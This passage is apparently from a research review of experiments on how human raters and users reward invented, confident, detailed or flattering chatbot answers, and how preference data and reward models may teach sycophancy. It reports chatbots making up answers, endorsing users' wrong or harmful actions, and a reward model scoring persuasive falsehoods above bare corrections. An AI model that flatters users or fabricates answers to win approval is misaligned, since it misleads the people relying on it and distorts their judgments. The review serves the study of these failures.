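Students were therefore much less likely to reject the same falsehood when it included specific details. Their willingness to share it hardly varied between versions, although students who rejected a claim were less willing to share it.

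The experiment used only five claims, and its participants were students of English. Because every claim was false, the experiment also can't show whether vague wording helped the students tell true claims from false ones or just made them more suspicious of both. Earlier findings on hedging, or wording that makes a claim more tentative, are mixed. Li and Fu cite one study in which hedging made news more credible and another in which it made claims less credible.

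Still, the possibility that people reward confidence and detail is worrying in the case of chatbots, which can easily invent a source and a number. An honest answer may have to be vague because the evidence is vague. Experiments with AI answers test this possibility more directly.

### Judging a headline and sharing it

People are much less careful about truth when they decide what to share. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus, formatted like Facebook posts, in March 2020. Half of the participants, chosen at random, judged whether each claim was accurate to the best of their knowledge. The others said whether they would consider sharing the story online.

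A headline's truth had a moderate effect on whether people judged it accurate (d = 0.657) but a very small effect on whether they were willing to share it (d = 0.121). 32.4 per cent more people were willing to share false headlines than rated them accurate. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found the same gap between judging and sharing in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*.

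Different people judged whether the headlines were true and said whether they would share them, so the experiment does not show that any individual would share a headline they would call false if asked. Researchers often summarise the result that way, and it is a reasonable reading. The experiment also recorded only what participants said they would share.

Two explanations compete. On the inattention account, people dislike sharing falsehoods but don't think about accuracy while they scroll through jokes, family photographs and counts of likes. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, express this as a formula for how much a person expects to gain from sharing a post:

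gain = −a₁ × β_F × F + a₂ × β₂ × C₂ + … + a_k × β_k × C_k

F stands for how false the post is, and each C for some other quality, such as how funny it is or how well it suits the person's politics. Each β measures how much the person cares about a quality. Each a is 1 if the person is thinking about that quality at the moment and 0 if not. People can attend to only a few qualities at a time, so some of the a's must be 0.

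Suppose somebody sees a false story about a shark on a flooded motorway. They value its humour at 2 and spreading a falsehood at −3. If they consider both, the total is −1 and they don't share it. If they don't think about accuracy, the total is 2 and they share it, even though their values are the same.

The rival explanation is that people share falsehoods knowingly, perhaps to troll, attack political opponents or cause chaos. In the formula, this means that β_F is small. This explanation, unlike the other, predicts that reminding people about accuracy will change nothing, because they already know the story is false.

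### Accuracy prompts and the dispute about them

In the simplest test, researchers ask participants to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline before the sharing task begins. When Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues did this with COVID-19 headlines, it nearly tripled the gap between people's stated willingness to share true headlines and false ones. In other experiments, asking how funny or entertaining a headline was did not have this effect, so the content of the question matters.

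Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, later pooled all 20 experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. For the prompt, some participants rated a headline, while others watched a 30-second video or read tips on spotting false news. Average willingness to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows.

| | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
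|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

Discernment rose by about 72 per cent, almost entirely because people became less willing to share false headlines. The prompts had the largest effect on headlines that other people had rated least plausible. This fits the inattention account, since thinking about accuracy should discourage people from sharing only those stories they can recognise as doubtful.

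The figure of 72 per cent makes the change sound larger than it was, because discernment was very low to begin with and willingness to share false headlines fell by only about a tenth. The early result is also less dramatic than it sounds, because three times the sharing effect of 0.121 is 0.363, only a little over half of the 0.657 for accuracy judgments. These experiments can't settle whether a single reminder restores only part of people's attention or many people have other reasons for sharing. They show that inattention accounts for some sharing of false news, but other people may still share it on purpose.

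The evidence also comes mostly from one group. Pennycook and Rand argue that this is an advantage, because they could include every experiment they had run, published or not, and analyse them all in the same way. They acknowledge that other groups have replicated the effect but questioned whether it fades quickly, whether it depends on people's politics, and whether it leads people to share less false content or more true content. In the pooled data, politics made no robust difference. The effect was larger among workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk than in more representative samples.

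The evidence is weakest on how long the effect lasts. It did not fade significantly during the experiments, but those were short. In a field experiment on Twitter, researchers sent a private message to users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two partisan right-wing sites, and asked them to judge one neutral headline. Over the next 24 hours, these users shared news from more trustworthy sources. The experiment was too small to detect longer-lasting effects, and it measured the reputation of the sources, not the truth of each article. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand say there is little reason to expect the effect of a single prompt to last long. They also do not know whether prompts work on the small group of users who share a great deal of misinformation.

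### What raters are asked

None of these experiments involved rating chatbots, so any conclusion about training data is an inference. Raters asked which answer is more accurate will probably behave like the people who judged headlines, while raters asked which answer they prefer may behave more like the people who decided what to share, because they can answer without thinking about accuracy.

A small extension of the inattention formula shows why this could matter. Suppose every rater finds a false answer 2 points more pleasing than the true one, but subtracts 3 points for falsehood when thinking about accuracy. Raters who think about accuracy will choose the true answer. If they think about it in only 40 per cent of comparisons, they will choose the false answer in the other 60 per cent. A reward model fitted to those choices will score the false answer about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm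 of 60/40), even though every rater would choose the true one on reflection.

Real rating tasks may be less vulnerable than this, because comparing two answers to the same question may draw attention to a factual disagreement between them. Written guidelines may help too, but guidelines read at the start of the day resemble a single accuracy prompt, whose effect may not last through hundreds of comparisons. Asking about accuracy with every pair of answers would probably be safer. A thumbs-up button comes with no question about accuracy, so it seems the most vulnerable to inattention.

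Asking raters about accuracy would only help with errors they could spot if they thought about them. Even when researchers asked whether a claim was true, repetition and exact-sounding details misled people, and people gave lower ratings to true claims that conflicted with their views. To avoid these errors, raters would need evidence to check answers against, as well as a question about accuracy.

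## Experiments in which people choose between AI answers

In four experiments with 300 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues found that people choose answers they know to be false. None of the experiments offered a true answer to the same question, and a larger study from 2026 found that people are most satisfied when they get true answers.

### An invented answer or no answer

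Each participant saw five pairs of ChatGPT responses and picked the one they preferred in each. In two of the experiments, the questions were about events too recent for ChatGPT to know about. In one response ChatGPT admitted this, and in the other it made something up. Participants learned this from the instructions. In the other two experiments, one response was ordinary text, while the other showed true statements in underlined bold and false ones in grey with a line through them.

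The researchers ran each comparison twice, with different people. The second time, the rejected response disappeared after each choice, and participants had to say whether a particular sentence in the response they had chosen was true. If they got it wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before correcting their answer.

| Choice | Follow-up question | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answer over admitted ignorance | No | 247 of 355 | 69.6% |
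| Invented answer over admitted ignorance | Yes | 273 of 400 | 68.3% |
| Unmarked text over marked text | No | 223 of 370 | 60.3% |
| Unmarked text over marked text | Yes | 192 of 375 | 51.2% |

Most participants who chose the invented answer seem to have known it was invented. When they then had to judge whether a sentence from it was true, they were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

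The paper's statistical tests treat every choice as independent, although each person made five. Someone who likes one invented answer will probably like the next, so 71 people choosing five times each provide less evidence than 355 people choosing once. In the worst case, where everybody makes the same choice all five times, the test statistic should be a fifth of what the paper reports. The statistic for preferring invented answers to admissions of ignorance without a follow-up question would then fall from 54.4 to 10.9, still well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The statistic for preferring unmarked to marked text would fall from 15.6 to 3.1, which is not significant.

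As printed, the paper's table of choices by gender reverses the main result, with 247 choices for admitted ignorance and 108 for the invention. Its row labels are probably swapped, because the text, the statistical test and another table all show that people preferred the invention. For the version with a follow-up question, the number of choices is 400 in the text, 405 in the table by gender and 404 in the table by education. Errors this small wouldn't change the overall result much, but they are a reason to ignore the subgroup findings, some of which are also based on very few people. For example, people without a degree chose honesty 90 per cent of the time, but they made only ten choices, the number two participants would make.

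Participants' choices were very different from what they said they valued. In the second version of the invention experiment, they gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that it is important for ChatGPT to provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it is important to provide information even if it is incorrect. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food.

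Another explanation is that participants believed ChatGPT should be accurate but, when asked to choose, picked the response that was more interesting to read. They didn't need the information, and choosing the made-up answer did them no harm. Someone who had asked the question to settle a bet might choose differently. Preference data would look the same under either explanation.

The researchers also repeated the experiments with ChatGPT in place of the participants, giving it their ages, genders and levels of education. When there was no follow-up question, ChatGPT chose the answer that admitted ignorance 70.8 per cent of the time, compared with 30.4 per cent for the human participants. An LLM judge might penalise some falsehoods that human raters reward, at least when someone has told it which answer is false.

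The two experiments with marked text are much weaker evidence of a taste for falsehood. Both versions contained the false statements, and anyone who had looked at the marked version already knew which statements were false, so they lost nothing by choosing the unmarked one. Participants also commented that the unmarked text looked neater and that the marked text was more convenient for fact-checking. When they expected a question about the text, they chose the two versions about equally often. This suggests that people value marking when they have a use for it, although they may only have wanted to avoid the 30-second wait. The drop from 60 to 51 per cent could also be chance, since it would not be significant under the worst-case assumption about repeated choices.

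Some participants were probably not paying much attention. People who had chosen the marked version got a quarter of the follow-up questions wrong, even though the formatting showed which statements were true.

### When people can also get a true answer

People may choose an invented answer because they like it or because they dislike getting no answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared true answers, false answers and refusals in one experiment with 599 American adults. Each participant rated one response to each of 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a true and a false answer to every question.

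One group saw no refusals. The other four groups got the reply "I'm unable to answer that question", or nearly the same words, to either two or four of the 18 questions. Two of these groups also got a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of the true and false answers.

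Participants were most satisfied with true answers, followed by false answers and then refusals. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones. Refusals without a reason averaged just over 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Based on the reported averages, false answers scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals, about twice the gap between true and false answers.

In both studies, people preferred a false answer to no answer. The experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues could not test whether people prefer falsehood to truth, so they do not contradict the other study. Sharma and colleagues found that crowd-workers tended to choose a correction over a persuasive falsehood, which is also consistent with people ranking truth first. Even with that ranking, a language model trained to maximise these satisfaction ratings would do best to answer correctly when it can and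 make something up when it can't.

Nahar and colleagues say that participants preferred false answers to refusals despite recognising that false answers were less accurate than true ones. This is true on average, but nobody had told participants which answers were false. The average accuracy rating across all answers was 3.50, and true answers scored about 0.82 higher than false ones, which implies averages of about 3.9 for true answers and 3.1 for false ones. That puts false answers near the middle of the scale, so many participants may have half-believed them. The evidence that people will choose something they know to be false still comes mainly from the smaller and less careful study.

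The questions differed too. People can understand why a chatbot doesn't know about last week's events, but refusing an ordinary question about health or law looks like a failure. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when they were rare, but when they were twice as common, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant.

The evidence is mixed on whether people think better of a chatbot for admitting ignorance. Participants in the experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues commented that such admissions increased their trust in ChatGPT. If so, people who see a system refuse some questions should have more confidence in the answers it does give. Nahar and colleagues tested this and found that seeing refusals made no difference to how accurate people thought those answers were. They also found that people who strongly dislike uncertainty gave lower overall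 ratings to systems that refused, and were worse at telling true answers from false ones.

A few well-explained refusals might lower users' satisfaction only slightly. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.21 when the chatbot refused two questions and gave a reason, and 3.38 when it never refused, a barely significant difference. But a company choosing between the two chatbots on average ratings alone would still pick the one that never refused.

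### Detail and tone

An invented answer usually contains specific details and expresses no doubt, and either could be what attracts people. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied detail and confidence separately in an experiment with 304 Americans. Participants judged 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 to 100. They then read an AI response and could move the slider again.

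Detailed responses had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. Responses were hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly") in tone.

Detail multiplied the odds of people changing sides by about 2.4 (calculated from the reported coefficient of 0.87). A neutral tone multiplied those odds by about 2.1 compared with a hedged one. An emphatic tone had no significant effect on changing sides, though it did move people's sliders. On average, people moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones.

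Leaving out doubt seems to matter more for persuasion than sounding certain. Wu and colleagues noticed that the language model they used left out words such as "might" unless they asked for them. Its ordinary style was therefore the most persuasive, and a chatbot wouldn't need to learn to boast for its mistakes to be convincing.

The experiment measured belief, not preference, and the AI answered all the factual questions correctly. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent among participants who followed its answers. Li and Fu, by contrast, found that detail made false claims harder to reject. Together, the two experiments suggest that detail makes both true and false statements more convincing and so doesn't help people tell them apart.

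People don't always penalize hedging, either. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues in which well-expressed uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction than overconfident wording. Unlike a refusal, a response such as "probably Spain, but my information may be out of date" gives the user a tentative answer. Neither of the studies that compared false answers with admissions of ignorance tested such responses, so the penalty for them could be much smaller than the penalty for refusals.

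### How often chatbots take the user's side

People who ask a chatbot for advice on a quarrel with a friend often like to be told they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often chatbots give this response and how it affects people.

They first tested 11 language models on three sets of prompts. One set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. Another contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. Users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

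The study's main measure is the action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = responses that approve / (responses that approve + responses that disapprove)

The models sided with the user in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases and endorsed the harmful actions 47 per cent of the time on average. For the requests for advice, the human endorsement rate was 39 per cent, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher, according to the paper.

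The paper's best-known figure is that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This almost certainly means percentage points, because the captions describe the results as differences from a human baseline, which is 0 per cent for the Reddit posts, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. For the advice requests, the baseline is 39 per cent and the difference is 48. The models therefore endorsed about 87 per cent of the actions in those requests if the 48 is in percentage points, compared with about 58 per cent if it is an ordinary percentage. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at 49, but the average of the differences (48, 51 and 47) rounds to that number.

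The Reddit baseline is zero because the researchers selected only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A second group of readers would probably have sided with some of those posters. Cheng and colleagues report that their result also holds when they use judgments from paid crowdworkers. For the harmful actions, they give the models' rate but no human rate.

The endorsement rate also leaves out many responses. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o sorted the responses to the advice requests and harmful statements into four categories. The researchers excluded two of these, neutral responses and responses that helped the user without commenting on the action, because human annotators could not reliably tell them apart. For the harmful statements,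 this left a median of 1,432 out of 6,560 responses per model. The 47 per cent applies only to these remaining responses, in which the model took a clear position, so a typical model openly approved of the action in roughly a tenth of all cases. The preprint reports that models still approved far more often than humans when the researchers counted the excluded responses in other ways.

The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the preprint. The newest model tested was GPT-5, and several others were already old, so these rates may not apply to the chatbots people use in late 2026.

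### How people respond to a chatbot that takes their side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. They read a response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of the participant's actions.

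The table gives the estimated effect of an approving response compared with a disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, repeated (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
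| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also had more trust in the competence and moral soundness of the approving response. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

The first experiment also varied whether the response sounded warm or neutral, which made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, some participants were told that a person had written the response. They rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups about equally, so distrusting AI advice did not protect people from it. The response had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

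These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues considered one but found that people often took neutral responses as approval. The results therefore can't show whether people reward flattery or punish criticism. This matters to developers who want a chatbot to disagree tactfully, because people might rate tactful disagreement nearly as highly as flattery.

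The disapproving chatbot in the third experiment was also a poor model of good advice. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, it was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. The researchers had deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably in the right, and being less willing to apologise was not necessarily a mistake for them. The first two experiments are better evidence of harm because an independent group had judged the person to be in the wrong.

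The preference for approval was fairly modest when people discussed their own lives. Judging from the reported confidence interval, the difference of 0.46 in rated quality was about a third of a standard deviation. Assuming again that ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than one of the other chatbot about 59 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide to what raters would choose, because each participant saw just one chatbot. Seeing both might make the flattery more obvious or the criticism more annoying.

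Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on user satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more sycophantic. Their experiments support part of this argument, that people rate approving answers more highly. They did not train a model on the ratings, so they could not test whether training had this effect.

### Why users may not discover the mistake

Attractive falsehoods would be less of a problem if users later discovered them and rated the chatbot lower. But users need some doubt to do that, and sycophantic answers seem to reduce it. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a perfectly rational user can lose this doubt if they don't realise that the chatbot is choosing its examples to agree with them.

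In their model, a user has several hypotheses and assigns each a probability, p(h). The user tells the chatbot one of them, and is more likely to mention a hypothesis the more they believe it. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an example d that it picks because it fits the stated hypothesis. The user treats the example as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

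new belief in h = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d | h) is the probability of seeing the example if h is true, and p(d) is its overall probability given everything the user currently believes. The chatbot's examples come from the user's own hypotheses, so across many users example d also appears with probability p(d). The average new belief is found by multiplying the formula by p(d) and adding up over all possible examples. The p(d) cancels, and the probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1, which leaves p(h), the belief users started with, so on average users learn nothing from the conversation.

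Individual users still become more certain. Suppose 100 people each think that explanation A has a 70 per cent chance of being true and explanation B a 30 per cent chance. Seventy mention A to the chatbot and 30 mention B, and each sticks with that explanation through a long conversation in which the chatbot gives supporting examples. Seventy people end up nearly sure of A and 30 nearly sure of B. The average belief in A is still 70 per cent, but if B is true, most of the group are now confidently wrong. If the examples had come from the real world instead, all 100 would have moved towards B.

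Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another example. Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule and so doesn't reveal the mistake.

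| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot, and they became much less confident. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guess). People who saw contradicting examples and people who saw confirming ones did not differ significantly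 in how often they found the rule. The puzzle is abstract, with nothing at stake, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about.

Still, the examples all fitted the real rule, so they misled people without being false. A fact-checker checking each reply separately would have found nothing wrong. Users would have had no obvious reason to complain either, because they came away more certain that they were right. Batista and Griffiths also describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues, where short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated its responses more highly.

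A chatbot's answer can also stop people from noticing that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also ask an AI for advice. The researchers had picked questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

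In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In another experiment, which showed the advice automatically, people declined 35 per cent without the AI and 1 per cent with it. In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. People this confident in a wrong answer are unlikely to give the chatbot a low rating for it.

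Financial incentives helped only a little. In one experiment, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Those with access to the AI asked for its advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. But they declined to answer only 8 per cent of the questions, up from 2 per cent without the incentives, while people with the same stakes but no AI declined 41 per cent.

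Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants may have had good reason to expect better. The researchers used a relatively weak model, and the stronger ones they tested often answered the same questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest. People who have found chatbots reliable in the past could reasonably trust one about a turtle they can't remember. But a chatbot's good record also makes its occasional made-up answers harder to catch.

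## What recorded human ratings reward

People who pick invented or flattering answers in an experiment might choose differently in the rating tasks that supply training data. Several large collections of these ratings are public, so researchers can check. Raters favour agreement with the user, but only weakly, and the preference varies a good deal between collections.

### Finding a preference in stored choices

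Records of human ratings show which of two answers a rater preferred, but not why. To find out, researchers label how the two answers differ, such as which is more polite or more accurate, and test which labels predict the rater's choice. Simply counting how often answers with each quality win can mislead, because qualities can occur together. For example, answers that agree with the user may also be friendlier, and raters may care only about friendliness. Regression, a statistical method, can separate the two by estimating the effect of each quality while holding the others constant.

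Sharma and colleagues carried out the founding study of this kind. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for which Anthropic asked crowd-workers to choose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, humour, politeness and agreement with the user's views. Each feature got a score φ of 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

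P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap in reward split into 23 named parts. It correctly predicted the winner in 71.3 per cent of held-out comparisons. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72 per cent, so the 23 parts seem to cover most of what can be predicted about these choices.

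No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50 to 56 per cent. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most influential features, and truthfulness also helped. When the user is mistaken, a truthful answer has to disagree with them. If truthfulness and agreement each had the full 6-point effect, they would cancel out, and something else, such as tone, would decide between a correction and an answer that repeats the mistake.

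Sharma and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by leaving out a sixth of the data at a time, and then individual features. Agreement stayed near the top throughout, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Agreement also had a small advantage because its score combines two overlapping labels, one for views the user states and one for views the user implies, while every other feature has a single label.

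The weight on truthfulness is harder to trust, because the labels for which answer was more truthful came from GPT-4. If a convincing error misled both GPT-4 and the crowd-workers, the analysis counted the crowd-workers' choice as a preference for the truth. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2 as the labeller, but another language model could easily make the same mistakes.

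### A polished falsehood against a correction

In many conversations the user has made no mistake, so a regression over all of them is only indirect evidence of what raters do when there is a mistake to correct. Sharma and colleagues tested this case with 266 misconceptions, in the experiment where crowd-workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers also ran the answers through the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. That reward model had learned from human ratings of helpfulness and AI ratings of harmlessness.

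Each misconception had three answers. A person wrote a bare correction, and a language model wrote a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The third answer agreed with the misconception. To make it as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

The Claude 2 reward model scored the answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

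Both corrections were true, so truth can't explain the difference between these results. Explanation apparently raised the reward model's scores a great deal. This is partly good news for developers, since a true answer can score higher than a persuasive falsehood if it is equally well developed. But a short, correct answer nearly always scored lower than a long, wrong one. The researchers had also put the wrong answers through a selection that ordinary chatbot answers don't get, to imitate a very capable sycophantic model.

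The figure of 45 per cent probably reflects both a preference for flattery and a failure to identify falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues defined the hardest misconceptions as those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and its reward model may also have been unable to identify them as false. Some of the hardest are also debatable, such as the claims that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking and that the Weight Watchers programme is sensible and long-standing. The researchers call their list a proof of concept and accept that some of its statements may be true.

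### Confident wording that hides errors

In the regression, an authoritative tone predicted raters' preferences about as strongly as agreement did. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested tone experimentally, using answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of which answers contained errors.

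The second finding is more troubling. A developer who suspects that raters reward style might ask them to mark errors separately and train on those marks instead. If a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, the marks will have the same bias as the overall scores. The paper also reports that overall scores reflect many kinds of error but underweight factual mistakes and inconsistency.

Like exact details, a confident tone helps both true and false answers, but it favours the false answer when an honest one would have to express doubt.

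### Agreement with a user who is right

Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because the user is right. Suppose users state an opinion in 100 conversations and are right in 80 of them, and each time a rater chooses between an answer that agrees and one that disagrees. Raters who care only about truth will choose the agreeing answer 80 times. Someone who counted these choices without checking the opinions would wrongly conclude that the raters preferred flattery.

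Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness in their regression, which reduced this problem but did not remove it. Their agreement feature also covers preferences, so giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe counts as agreeing with the user.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used an LLM judge that first labelled the user's claim as, for example, valid, contested, unsupported or invalid, then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). On 299 test examples, the judge's verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92 per cent of the time. The human raters were three of the paper's authors, who had discussed the cases they disagreed on.

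The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They kept the examples in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded examples. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers split each choice into pairs.

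| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the first column of percentages minus the third, in percentage points. It is small partly because so many pairs were tied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Sharma and colleagues found a similarly mild preference in HH-RLHF (56 per cent for the most influential features), using different labels and different LLM judges.

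The results change when the comparisons are grouped by the kind of claim the user made. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

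The crowd-workers behind HH-RLHF rewarded agreement much more when the user had a valid point. On moral and interpersonal questions, Chatbot Arena voters rewarded it most when the user's claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes of the claim, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, the preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points, and in Community Alignment it stayed near zero.

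Some of these groups may be small, since the paper includes any with more than 100 comparisons. If the Chatbot Arena group for invalid moral claims barely reached that number and half its pairs were tied, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. A gap of 23.4 points would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but in groups that small, the gaps of +3.4 and −2.3 easily could.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because their raters had different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may just pick a favourite, while a participant in a study of values may think harder about what a good answer should do. If so, Chatbot Arena is probably the best guide to thumbs-up data, which also come from ordinary users who aren't given rating instructions. It also has the clearest evidence that people reward unwarranted agreement.

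### How far this weakens the earlier account

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. This is fair for the overall preference, which was weak in two datasets and almost absent in the third. Some of that preference came from raters rewarding correct answers.

For invalid claims, raters who wanted accuracy would favour the answer that challenged the user, so the gap should be well below zero. The gaps were +3.4 and −2.3 points, which means raters were close to indifferent between an answer that challenged a bad claim and one that went along with it. Across all the claims that called for correction, chosen answers were slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about equally likely in Community Alignment. A reward model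 trained on such choices would give little extra reward for correcting users.

Rewarding correct answers can also teach a model to favour agreement. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, the preferred response will usually agree with the user because the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward. This link is easier to learn because a model can recognise agreement from the conversation alone, whereas recognising truth requires knowledge of the subject.

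There is less evidence on plain factual errors. The paper's main table includes invalid moral claims but not invalid factual ones, so the large gap for Chatbot Arena concerns something closer to social sycophancy. The misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues tests factual errors more directly, and the crowd-workers in it mostly preferred the truth.

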